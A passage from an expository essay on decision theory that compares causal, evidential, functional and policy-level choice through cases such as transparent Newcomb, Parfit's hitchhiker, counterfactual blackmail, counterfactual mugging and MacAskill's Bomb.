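It is also unclear whether the agent should hold these beliefs. If the predictor runs a simulation that she can't distinguish from herself, it seems reasonable for her to be uncertain about which one she is. But Cooper and colleagues also suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction that involves no simulation, on the grounds that she should treat anything guaranteed to act as she does as a copy of herself. That is much harder to accept, because a forecast based on someone's school records has no experiences and faces no boxes, and it is difficult to see how she could seriously wonder whether she is that forecast. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, but a causalist who thinks two-boxing is right has little reason to adopt such beliefs.

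### The cost of comparing every policy

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of observations. With two acts and 20 observations, there are more than a million policies, whereas an agent that waits for the observation has only two acts to compare. The number grows even faster if the agent acts repeatedly. Suppose it receives one of two observations and then performs one of two acts, ten times in a row. It could face 2,046 sequences of one to ten observations, and a policy assigns an act to each. The number of policies is then 2 to the power 2,046, which has more than 600 digits.

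McAllister notes that the agent only has to calculate expected utilities once if it remembers the best mapping, which it can then use to respond to every later input. But even for this small problem, no realistic computer could finish the calculation by checking the policies one by one.

When the value of each act doesn't depend on what the agent would do in other situations, as with the umbrella, the agent can choose each act separately without going through the long list of policies. No such shortcut works in general. A predictor could pay an agent only if it follows one particular policy in every detail, and an agent that didn't already know which one might have to check them all. A workable method of choosing policies therefore has to assume something about how the environment can respond to them.

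Choosing a whole policy also depends heavily on the agent's prior beliefs. Before it has observed anything, the agent needs beliefs about how the world would respond to each policy, including whether there are any predictors and how accurate they are. An ordinary learner could learn much of this along the way. An agent that chooses its policy at the start can plan to respond to what it learns, but it has to evaluate those plans using its initial beliefs, even if they are poor.

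### Supposing a policy one will not follow

Even unlimited computing power would not solve the problem of counterfactuals. In McAllister's formula, the agent needs a value of M(f, E) for every mapping f that, as far as it knows, it might be implementing. If the agent is a deterministic program, it implements exactly one mapping, so it still has to reason from a logically false premise about every other one. UDT 1.1 removes only the difficulty of working out how one of the agent's outputs bears on its others. In the five-and-ten problem there is only one observation, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. A spurious proof about what a policy would pay can therefore mislead the agent just as badly as one about an act.

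The disagreement about what to hold fixed also arises when an agent chooses a policy in advance. Cooper and colleagues define the best prior policy as EDT would, by conditioning on the agent's policy, and point out that CDT can give a different answer. If the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, an agent who chooses a policy at any time after her birth should still choose two-boxing by CDT's standards, because no policy she adopts can affect the forecast. If she holds the forecast fixed when she compares policies, choosing earlier helps only if the choice comes before whatever the forecast depends on.

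Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that ranks policies by their expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis it considers possible. They tested it on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chose a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy α, which they varied from 0.5 to 1, read this policy and forecast one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). One-boxing is better when α is above 0.55, and two-boxing is better when it is below. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy in both cases. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on the policy, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent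 that maximised expected reward over p using the same formula would have done equally well. The experiment shows that the agent calculates correctly when given the right counterfactuals, but it doesn't test whether an agent could work them out itself.

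## Cases where acting on the evidence and following the best policy diverge

An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella does the same thing whether she chooses an act or a policy, but the two methods can lead to different behavior when a predictor is involved.

The disagreement can come from whether the agent is choosing an act or a policy, or from what she allows to vary with her choice, especially someone's forecast. In some cases it comes from both.

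### A million dollars in plain view

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. A predictor that is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it forecast that the agent would take only that box on seeing both full. The agent sees that the $1,000,000 is there.

Under CDT, she should take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and she can't affect what is in them. EDT gives the same answer, because she has already conditioned on the $1,000,000 box being full.

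To choose a policy instead, she goes back to the beliefs she held before looking and lets the forecast vary with the policy:

- one box if it is full, both if it is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- one box either way: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes either way: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000
- both if it is full, one if it is empty: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010

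Under the best policy, she leaves the $1,000 behind when she sees the million. Followers of CDT and EDT would take both boxes, but they rarely see the million, because the predictor can usually work out what they would do and so leaves the second box empty.

FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, also recommends taking one box. An agent who sees the million sets the output that her decision procedure returns for the observation "full", but she doesn't condition on the box being full. She therefore evaluates two-boxing as if the predictor had probably foreseen it and shown her an empty box, even though she sees a full one. Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane", but whether it is rational is a separate question from how FDT reaches it.

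Suppose she follows FDT but first updates on her evidence, discarding every imagined case that conflicts with what she sees. The box then stays full whatever output she imagines, so she takes both boxes. She could instead update only on things that don't depend on her procedure, such as the result of a coin toss, and let the contents of the box change with her output. She then takes one box if she is confident that the predictor read her correctly.

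EDT disagrees with the best policy here because it evaluates a single act given what the agent has seen, rather than a policy for everything she might see. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold, which would stop her from updating on the contents and so lead her to take one box.

But ranking policies instead of acts isn't enough for a follower of CDT if she does it after the predictor has left, because she still holds the contents of the boxes fixed, as she does in the standard problem.

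### A ride out of the desert

In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. To the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, CDT and EDT both tell her to keep the money. She is already safe, and paying would only make her $1,000 poorer. An FDT agent who holds her observation fixed reasons in the same way. If she can foresee this while she is still in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. The two policies have these values:

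- pay in the city: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990
- refuse in the city: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × −$1,000,000 = −$990,000

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is exactly equivalent to taking one box when both are transparent. Being in the city corresponds to seeing the full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000. Adding $1,001,000 to the values of paying and refusing gives $990,010 and $11,000, which are the values of one-boxing and two-boxing after seeing the million, for an agent who takes both boxes when the second is empty.

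Yet many people who would take both boxes think that the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is a matter of framing, since one story draws attention to the money left behind and the other to a death in the desert. A hitchhiker who refused to pay would also be betraying someone who saved her life. To test whether this affects people's judgment, one could imagine a driver who wants the $1,000 burned and gains nothing from it. Anyone who then stops thinking that she should give up the money was probably responding to the promise or to a debt of gratitude, neither of which appears in the calculation.

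The hitchhiker can still influence the driver's judgement while she is in the desert. If she chooses her policy then, even CDT favours paying, because a firm intention to pay causes the driver to believe her. Choosing a policy instead of a single act is therefore enough to favour paying, as long as she evaluates policies from a time before the driver judges her. If she evaluates them only in the city, she also has to let the driver's past judgement vary with her policy.

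### Blackmail that depends on the victim's policy

In the hitchhiker's case, the best policy makes a welcome observation more likely. The best policy can also prevent an unwelcome observation, as in a case that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls counterfactual blackmail. A wealthy AI system trades on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly builds a virus that would crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the system can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very cautious and deploys the virus only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

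If the virus is already in place, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. EDT also recommends paying if the system allows a small chance that the researcher misjudged it. Otherwise, refusing has probability zero once the virus is in place, so EDT can't assign it a value. FDT with the observation held fixed also recommends paying.

A policy of paying leads the researcher to deploy the virus and costs $100 million. A policy of refusing costs nothing, because he never deploys it. Refusing can be the better policy even if his predictions are imperfect. If he is right with probability α about both payers and refusers, paying has an expected cost of α × $100 million and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − α) × $150 million, so refusing is better whenever α is above 60%. If he mistakenly deploys the virus against a refuser, she loses $50 million more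 than she would by paying.

Soares and Fallenstein attribute this disagreement to scope. A version of CDT that ranks policies instead of acts refuses to pay if it evaluates the policies from a time when the choice of policy can still affect the researcher's prediction.

Retro blackmail changes the timing. The researcher works from the system's original source code, and the system can modify itself after he obtains the code but before he decides whether to deploy the virus. It would do well to make itself refuse to pay, because he could foresee this from the original code and would then leave it alone. But CDT holds his conclusions about the original code fixed, even when it ranks policies, because nothing the system does now can causally affect them. If he has concluded that it will pay, becoming a refuser only raises its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate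 that a CDT system certain he has concluded this would pay $49 million to avoid the modification.

Choosing a policy is therefore not enough in retro blackmail. The system also needs to treat the researcher's prediction as varying with its choice, as FDT does.

A third case, evidential blackmail, separates EDT from CDT. The system assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the system would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and it wouldn't. In the message, he explains all this and asks for the money.

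On receiving it, a follower of EDT pays. Given that she pays, there is no scandal and she loses $100 million, but given that she refuses, there is one and she loses $150 million. A follower of CDT refuses, since paying has no effect on the scandal. The policy calculation supports refusing too:

- pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = an expected loss of $100.2 million
- refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = an expected loss of $0.6 million

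If the agent's policy is to refuse, the message comes only when there is a scandal, but refusing doesn't make a scandal more likely. EDT gives the right answer here if the agent either ranks policies before the message arrives or holds the scandal fixed when she compares acts. Yudkowsky and Soares show that an agent following their FDT also refuses in a similar case about termites. But an agent who follows FDT and discards every imagined case that conflicts with having received the message will pay, just as she would under uncorrected EDT. When she imagines paying, only cases without a scandal are left, and when she imagines refusing, only cases with one are left.

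### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* introduced a case in which, unlike in the cases so far, the agent's policy doesn't affect how likely she is to face the choice. A perfectly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

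She first hears of the arrangement after the toss, so she could not commit herself to paying beforehand. Nesov notes that someone who knew in advance could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, because the coin has already landed tails and the only thing that still depends on her act is whether she loses $100.

By the beliefs she would have held before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

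0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Policy-level choice therefore tells her to hand over the money, although she knows that she won't get anything for it.

Scope explains this disagreement more clearly than any of the others. FDT's less strict way of updating could lead an agent to take one box, pay the driver and refuse the counterfactual blackmailer, but it doesn't lead her to pay Omega. The coin doesn't depend on her procedure, so it stays tails whatever output she imagines, and the $10,000 is available only if it lands heads. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* makes a related distinction. Theories that update can be expected to do well when the payoff depends only on what the agent would do given the observation she actually receives. Updateless theories are also meant for problems where the payoff depends on what she would do given some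 other observation.

She also cannot defend paying by saying that a refuser would never have been in this situation, because the coin lands tails for half of all refusers. By contrast, a two-boxer rarely sees a full transparent box.

Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the branches of reality that some interpretations of quantum mechanics describe, so the agent can't be paying to benefit versions of herself in other branches. The past and the laws of nature therefore determined before the toss that the coin would land tails, and the 50% in the calculation reflects only her ignorance. Whether she should pay then depends on which beliefs count as her prior. If h is her prior credence in heads, a policy of paying has an expected value of 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive only when h is above about 1%. If her prior beliefs had included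 the state of the coin, the best policy would have been to refuse.

People's answers also depend on the details of the story. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports Yudkowsky's argument that most people say they would pay if Omega regularly asked such questions. A payer would then average $4,950 per toss and would almost certainly have a net gain before long. In the original story, she faces a single toss and has already lost it.

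### Paying on either side of the coin

The obvious reply to Omega is that the coin landed tails, so what would have happened after heads doesn't matter. Chris Leong and another writer, Cousin_it, independently proposed a case in which an agent who reasons this way may end up poorer however the coin lands. LessWrong describes it as a symmetric variant of counterfactual mugging, called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result and asks her for $100 either way. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed on the other side. She has four policies:

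| Policy | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Prior expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |

In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying does better only on average, and it leaves an agent who sees tails $100 worse off. In the present case, by contrast, an agent who always pays ends up $9,900 better off than one who never pays, whichever way the coin lands. An agent can therefore prefer the policy of always paying even if she cares only about what actually happens.

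The case gets its name from the other two policies, paying only after heads and paying only after tails. Suppose the coin lands heads, and she holds fixed what she would have done after tails. Refusing then leaves her $100 better off, whether or not she would have paid after tails. The same reasoning applies if the coin lands tails. But if she would refuse after either result, she gets nothing, like two prisoners who both defect. Always paying therefore beats never paying however the coin lands, but it doesn't always beat the other policies. If the coin lands heads, an agent who pays only after tails gets $100 more than one who always pays.

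An agent can also decide to pay without choosing a policy. Suppose she has just seen heads. She would have reasoned in much the same way after tails, so paying now is evidence that she would have paid then, and therefore that Omega will give her the $10,000. EDT recommends paying if this raises the probability of the prize by more than one percentage point, since 1% of $10,000 is $100. FDT with the observation held fixed also recommends paying if a single output of her procedure determines both answers. She gives no weight to what would have happened after tails, but she lets Omega's prediction vary with her act, as a one-boxer does in the standard Newcomb's problem.

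The explanation for the disagreement therefore depends on how she thinks her two answers are related. If she treats them as independent, only choosing a policy rather than an act leads her to pay, but if she treats them as linked, letting the prediction vary is enough. This weakens the case as an argument for choosing policies, because a follower of EDT who would refuse in counterfactual mugging may well pay here. The link seems likely to survive even if Omega makes the two decisions differ by asking for $100 after heads and $200 after tails, since both sums are small next to the prize and someone who pays one would probably pay the other.

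Leong's later post, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a button instead. An agent who doesn't care what happens if the coin lands the other way would press it. She would do so whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she ends up worse off in both cases. Leong expects some readers to doubt that perfect predictors could exist, but thinks it would be surprising if a decision theory failed with them and had no deeper problem.

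### Observations that the agent could never make

Perfect predictors also make the cases hard to describe. Suppose the predictor in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem never makes a mistake. An agent who always takes both boxes then never sees the million, because the predictor leaves the box empty based on what she would do if she saw it. But she doesn't see the million in any consistent course of events, so it is unclear what the predictor has predicted.

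Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor* describes the same problem for the hitchhiker. If the driver is infallible, a hitchhiker who never pays can't end up in the city. Supposing that she is there contradicts the rest of the story, so one could "prove" that she pays as easily as that she doesn't.

In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong considers two ways out before offering his own. The first is to give the driver a tiny chance of error. Suppose he draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives everyone a lift if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if he draws 120, we can imagine that he drew 1, in which case someone who never pays does reach the city. But an agent might reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one, so the answer for one needn't apply to the other.

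In the second, the driver asks only whether this hitchhiker could consistently be in the city, and picks her up if she could. It is then unclear what is special about a hitchhiker who couldn't consistently be there. She can't meaningfully commit to refusing in an impossible situation, since all contradictory situations seem alike.

Leong's own answer is to treat the observation as an input to the agent's procedure. For the hitchhiker, it works like this:

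1. Describe the world in which she has reached the city, but leave out how she decides. Some hitchhikers could consistently be in this world, namely those who pay.
2. Write down what such a hitchhiker would have observed, starting with the rules of the game, then the desert, then the city.
3. Give this sequence of observations to the procedure of the hitchhiker who never pays. The act that the procedure returns is what she "would do" in the city.

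She refuses, and no contradiction arises. Her decision procedure can take the situation as input even though she can never be in it. In the same way, a program that converts dates into days of the week may return "Tuesday" for 30 February, even though that date never occurs. With the transparent boxes, the predictor gives the agent's procedure the observation "both boxes are full", finds that it returns "take both", and leaves the second box empty.

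This requires the predictor to examine how the agent responds to a *representation* of a situation, which it could do by reading her code or simulating her. If it could only foresee actual events, it would find none in which she faces a full box, so it could not report what she would do with one.

The predictor must also specify the input precisely. Leong points out that several sequences of observations might lead to the same situation, and that details which normally make no difference could change how the agent responds to an impossible situation. An agent who knows that she always takes both boxes and believes the predictor to be perfect might infer from seeing the million that one of her beliefs is false or that she is inside the predictor's simulation. Her response is still a definite output, but it may differ from what she would do in an ordinary room with a million dollars in it.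 Leong adds that Cousin_it had discussed the problem years before and had found that inconsistent situations can lead to spurious counterfactuals, as in the five-and-ten problem.

Policy-level choice requires this answer, because the agent has to compare policies that specify what to do on seeing a full box, even if following them would prevent her from ever seeing one. The observations she "might receive" therefore have to include some that a given policy rules out. Leong later recognised that UDT already works much like this. Act-level theories don't have to cover such observations, since they apply only to observations the agent has made. But EDT again can't assign a value to an act with probability zero, which here is taking both boxes when the second is full.

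### The recommendations compared

In the table, the predictors very occasionally make mistakes, which avoids that difficulty. In FDT "with updating", the agent discards every imagined case that conflicts with her observation. In the last column, she lets the forecasts vary with her policy.

| Case and observation | CDT | EDT | FDT with updating | Policy-level choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb's problem, on seeing the million | Take both | Take both | Take both | Take one |
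| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Counterfactual blackmail, once the virus is in place | Pay | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Evidential blackmail, on receiving the message | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, after either result | Refuse | Pay if her two answers are correlated closely enough | Pay if one output determines both answers | Pay |

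## Whether rationality judges acts or policies

Someone who sees a million dollars in a transparent box gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, but the people who see the million are mostly those who would leave the $1,000 behind. Hardly anyone disputes either claim, though people disagree about which one a rational agent should act on once she sees the money.

### The argument from wealth

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) points out that followers of EDT can't rely on this argument, because they also end up poor when both boxes are transparent. Someone who sees the million and still leaves the $1,000 behind could ask them the same question. If wealth is the test, following the best policy does better than following either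 EDT or CDT.

Greene also gives a reason for accepting this test. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all prevent a person from getting what she wants, but it would be odd if being rational did too. Suppose two people have the same goals and abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck. If one regularly does better, it is natural to think that she decides more rationally.

None of this requires determinism, since one-boxers would be richer on average even if the predictor were only slightly better than chance.

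The comparison depends on how one measures success. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz observes that among people who face a full transparent box, followers of CDT leave with more money than followers of FDT. If a blackmailer will ruin someone unless she pays $1, she also does far better by paying. FDT does better only if we also count the situations that an agent's dispositions help her to reach or avoid. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count these, and an engineer who wanted to build an agent that does well over its whole lifetime would count them.

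But Schwarz doubts that the engineer would choose FDT. She could instead build an agent that follows CDT but has different desires. An agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with a blackmailer than pay, so blackmailers would leave it alone. Twins who cared about each other's prison sentences would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Such agents would still take both transparent boxes, but he notes that this choice practically never arises. His proposal explains how evolution could have produced people who resist blackmail without following FDT, but it doesn't help someone who already has her desires and wants to know what to do.

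Schwarz adds that somebody might punish agents for using FDT. Greene excludes such cases, arguing that a flu treatment isn't ineffective just because someone poisons everybody who takes it. In a fair test, rewards may depend on what an agent does or what someone expects her to do, but not on which theory she uses. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, since the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever her reasons.

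Schwarz's Procreation case is harder to exclude. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. Followers of CDT have much better lives here. A defender of FDT could reply that its followers are more likely to exist at all, but then the two sides are again measuring success differently. FDT's advice also requires the man to treat his father's choice as varying with his own, which is a stronger assumption than that his character affects how others treat him.

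### When it pays to be irrational

In "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981), David Lewis replied to one-boxers that the predictor reserved the million dollars for people it expected to choose irrationally, so it was never available to a rational agent.

Some people read Lewis as claiming that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. Greene replies that this claim would be false, because the predictor looks for one-boxing, not irrationality. He thinks Lewis meant only that the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, which happens to be irrational. On that reading, causalists should accept that rational agents do worse in this case. Lewis's answer gives causalists a consistent explanation of why one-boxers are richer, which is enough to block the inference from wealth to rationality. But it assumes that one-boxing is irrational, so it can't be an argument for two-boxing.

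Derek Parfit made the more general point that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In Schwarz's example, a man called Donald pays a blackmailer who would have left him alone if he had been irrational enough to refuse and she had known it. On Parfit's view, it would have been rational for Donald to turn himself into someone who refuses, if he could, but his later refusal would still be irrational.

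A causalist can therefore accept everything that defenders of policies say about the value of certain dispositions. She denies only that an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition worth acquiring. Beliefs seem to work similarly. If someone offered a woman $1,000,000 to believe that the Moon is made of cheese, she might sensibly take a pill that gave her this belief, but the belief would still be unreasonable.

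A defender of policies can answer that a belief is supposed to be true whether or not it benefits the believer, while an act has no comparable standard apart from getting the agent what she wants. This seems to me the real disagreement, and comparing how much money agents end up with doesn't resolve it. Jesse Clifton argues in a co-written post that rational decision-making can't be reduced to "winning" and must rest partly on non-pragmatic principles.

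### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Suppose a follower of CDT learns on Monday that a predictor will scan her on Tuesday and offer her the two boxes on Wednesday. She would pay up to $979,000 on Monday to turn herself into a one-boxer, because the change would make the predictor more likely to predict one-boxing. An agent who already follows the best policy would not want to change. A theory is reflectively consistent if an agent who follows it would not choose to replace it. CDT is not, and defenders of FDT take this as evidence that CDT is mistaken.

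Parfit's distinction provides a reply here too, because a theory of rational action might correctly recommend becoming irrational. CDT's followers also may not become followers of FDT. The woman who changes herself on Monday has a reason to make herself take one box if a predictor scans her later, but not if it scanned her the previous Friday, since nothing she does on Monday can affect that forecast. Under the resulting theory, which writers on LessWrong call "son of CDT", she chooses a policy based on the beliefs and causal influence she had on Monday.

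*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* claims that people hardly need to worry about this difference, because exploiting it would require having predicted their earlier selves closely enough to tell whether they would adopt FDT or its near relative, and nobody has done so. This is plausible for humans, but it may not hold for a computer program whose designers kept copies of its original code, like the system in retro blackmail.

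An agent that judges everything by its original beliefs can also achieve reflective consistency easily. It will always approve of the policy those beliefs favour, even if they were badly mistaken, so a reflectively consistent agent may still choose poorly.

Like the argument from wealth, this argument does not depend on determinism. The woman has a reason to change herself whenever doing so would make a favourable forecast sufficiently more likely.

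### Commitments that nobody made

Nearly everyone agrees that an agent who can commit herself to one-boxing before the forecast should do so. The dispute is about an agent who had no opportunity or didn't take it. Leong argues that in a deterministic world she was committed anyway. He distinguishes two kinds of pre-commitment:

- A formal pre-commitment is something an agent does to bind herself, such as signing a contract, putting up assets as security or, for a program, rewriting its code.
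- An effective pre-commitment exists whenever it is already settled that the agent will perform a certain act, whether or not she has done anything to bind herself.

If determinism is true, everyone is effectively pre-committed to everything they will do, though they usually find out only when they decide. Leong thinks people concentrate on formal commitments because human predictors are poor at detecting any other kind. A perfect predictor, however, doesn't need to see a contract. An agent can therefore take one box because it would have been good to be committed to doing so, and she is sure to discover that she was committed.

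Effective pre-commitment removes one objection to one-boxing, that it is too late to commit. But a two-boxer was also committed all along, to taking both boxes. Effective pre-commitment is determinism applied to choices, so it applies to every possible choice and gives no reason to prefer one. Leong still needs the claim that an agent should choose as if selecting which commitment she had, which is the timeless counterfactual again.

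This is the only argument for policies that relies on determinism, and a weaker assumption would work almost as well. If an agent's character gave her a 99% chance of taking one box, a predictor could respond to that chance even if nothing had determined her act. Leong says something similar about quantum mechanics, which he thinks would commit people to probabilities rather than to particular choices.

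### Plans, resolutions and strategies

Philosophers worked on theories of this kind long before FDT. If an agent should sometimes act on a commitment that no longer benefits it, someone has to specify which commitments it should act on. Greene compares three answers.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier described a "constrained maximiser", who considers which plans would have been best to adopt as well as which acts are best now. In Greene's version, if following a plan that included a certain act maximised expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should now perform that act. But Gauthier didn't say *which* earlier time. Before the forecast, the best plan is to take one box, but after it the best plan is to take both.

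Gauthier later adopted a narrower view, on which an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. This works for promises like the hitchhiker's, since she is far better off paying $1,000 in the city than if she had never been willing to pay. It works less well for threats. Someone who threatens retaliation to deter an attack, and is attacked anyway, would usually be worse off retaliating than if she had never made the threat. On this view she should not retaliate, so a good predictor would not take her threat seriously.

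Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", from *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), acts on resolutions she has actually made. This fixes the time of evaluation, since she judges the plan from the moment she resolved to follow it. But she needs advance warning to make a resolution, and in the usual version of Newcomb's problem she first hears about the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her. She has made no resolution, so by McClennen's theory she should take both boxes.

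Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory (2010) replaces actual resolutions with hypothetical ones. The agent should follow the comprehensive strategy she would have chosen given her initial beliefs. This is very close to policy-level choice, and Meacham leaves open whether she should evaluate strategies causally or evidentially. Greene thinks either option causes trouble. An agent who evaluates them evidentially may give up smoking because of a lesion that smoking doesn't cause, while one who evaluates them causally needs to know whether she is choosing before or after the forecast.

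Suppose the predictor made its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent with no evidence doesn't know the date, so let q be her probability that it is before then. With a nearly perfect predictor, a strategy of one-boxing gains about $1,000,000 if the forecast is still to come, and costs $1,000 either way. She should therefore adopt it only if q is greater than about 0.1%. It is hard to see what could determine q, or why her choice in front of the boxes should depend on it. Greene suggests that FDT may avoid the problem, because it evaluates her options by what depends on the output of her procedure, not by what comes later in time.

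### A bomb in plain view

If hypothetical commitments always count, an agent may have to act on one even when the result is terrible. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill describes a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent, predicted that she would take the right box, and so put the bomb in the left one. If the prediction had been "left", the predictor would have put no bomb there. A note tells the agent all this. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her choices again.

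CDT and EDT tell her to pay the $100. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, tells her to take the left box, which contains the bomb. If her procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb in that box. A follower of FDT who first discarded every case that conflicts with what she sees would take the right box. MacAskill's objection therefore applies to policy-level choice in general, but not to every version of FDT.

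He thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent is certain what each act would bring about, she should choose the one with the highest utility. FDT violates it here. But under the same principle, the hitchhiker should keep her $1,000 once she has reached the city, and anyone who sees the million should take both boxes. Someone who wants the hitchhiker to pay because that is the best policy has already rejected Guaranteed Payoffs, though rejecting it looks much worse in Bomb.

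Defenders of FDT reply by comparing the policies before the agent has seen anything. If her policy is to take the left box even when she sees a bomb in it, she has one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death and otherwise pays nothing. If her policy is to take the right box when she sees a bomb, she is almost certain to lose $100. The first policy is better unless burning to death is as bad for her as losing about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. On this view, the fact that an agent burns doesn't show that her policy was bad, just as an occasional loss doesn't show that a gambling strategy is bad.

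The comparison with gambling is fair to the policy, but it doesn't fit the agent's situation when she chooses. Nobody should pay $100 for a ticket with one chance in a trillion trillion of winning a million dollars, but someone who knows that her ticket will win should buy it. The agent in Bomb knows that she is the exception. Her prior beliefs explain why she might have wanted to be someone who takes the left box, but not why she should still follow those beliefs after learning that they no longer describe her situation.

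A different defence relies on the simulation. Suppose the predictor showed the simulated agent a bomb, and she couldn't tell that she was simulated. An agent who sees a bomb and is sure that she would take the left box should conclude that she is almost certainly the simulation, because a real agent like her hardly ever sees a bomb. If she cares about the real agent, taking the left box looks sensible. But an agent who expects to take the right box should think there is about an even chance that she is real, which makes the left box look terrible. Each expectation supports the corresponding choice, so this defence gives an agent who intends to pay the $100 no reason to change her mind.

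*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* restates the case without the simulation or the note. The note caused a problem because an agent who always did the opposite of what it predicted would make an honest, accurate note impossible. In the new version, the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. One reader suggested a different ending, in which the agent sees the bomb and begins to doubt herself. Because the predictor is so reliable, the bomb is much better evidence that her commitment is weak than that the predictor made a mistake. She takes the right-hand box, as the predictor had forecast.

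The Bomb case depends on the predictor being fallible, because someone who would take the left box on seeing a bomb could never see one if the predictor were perfect. This is true whether or not her choice is determined.

### Two experiments

Greene thinks the two sides may be correctly answering different questions. He treats decision problems as imaginary experiments, in which one changes something and observes the result. In James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, your bank account replaces the opaque box. On Friday, a psychologist deposits $1,000,000 in your account if he predicts that you will refuse the $1,000 he will offer you on Monday.

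In one experiment, we vary only the act and control for everything it doesn't cause, including Friday's deposit, and find that accepting leaves you $1,000 richer. In another, we vary the decision theory that people use, starting early enough for their theories to affect the psychologist's prediction. People whose theory implies that they should refuse usually find a million dollars in their accounts. Both results are causal, so Greene concludes that even someone who thinks only about causes can favour one-boxing if they consider the effects of varying the theory instead of the act.

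The same approach gives the usual answer about the smoking lesion. Neither a person's act nor her decision theory causes the lesion, so in both experiments abstaining deprives her of the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer. EDT corresponds to a third experiment, which measures a correlation because it records how people fare after each act without controlling for the prediction.

In his original story, Nozick specifies only that the agent has great confidence in the predictor, which doesn't guarantee that one-boxers are actually rich. Greene therefore compares average results in a version where the agent's beliefs are accurate. This makes the comparison fair, but it averages over many hypothetical people, and the one person choosing may know that she is unusual.

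MacAskill draws a related distinction from moral philosophy. We can evaluate acts, characters, rules or decision procedures, and the best option in one category may not produce the best in another. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player needs other rules to choose her next move. MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between claims about agents and claims about acts when they say that FDT gets more utility.

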